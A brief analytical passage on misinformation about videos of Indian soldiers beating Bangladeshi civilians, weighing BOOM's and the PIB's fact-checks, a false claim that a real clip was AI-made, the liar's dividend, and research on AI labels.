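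The beating and drill clips have different sources, different dates and different false captions, so they are almost certainly different videos. BOOM's work on the drill clip therefore can't show that the PIB's clip was real, but the Law TV post can.

The false AI claim gave the Indian government no obvious advantage, because the true explanation already cleared its soldiers. This makes it a poor example of the liar's dividend. The mistake was still harmful, because anyone who believed the claim would think the beating of Bangladeshi civilians had never happened.

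If Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result holds for video, AI labels on other posts might have made the false captions on these three real videos a little easier to believe.
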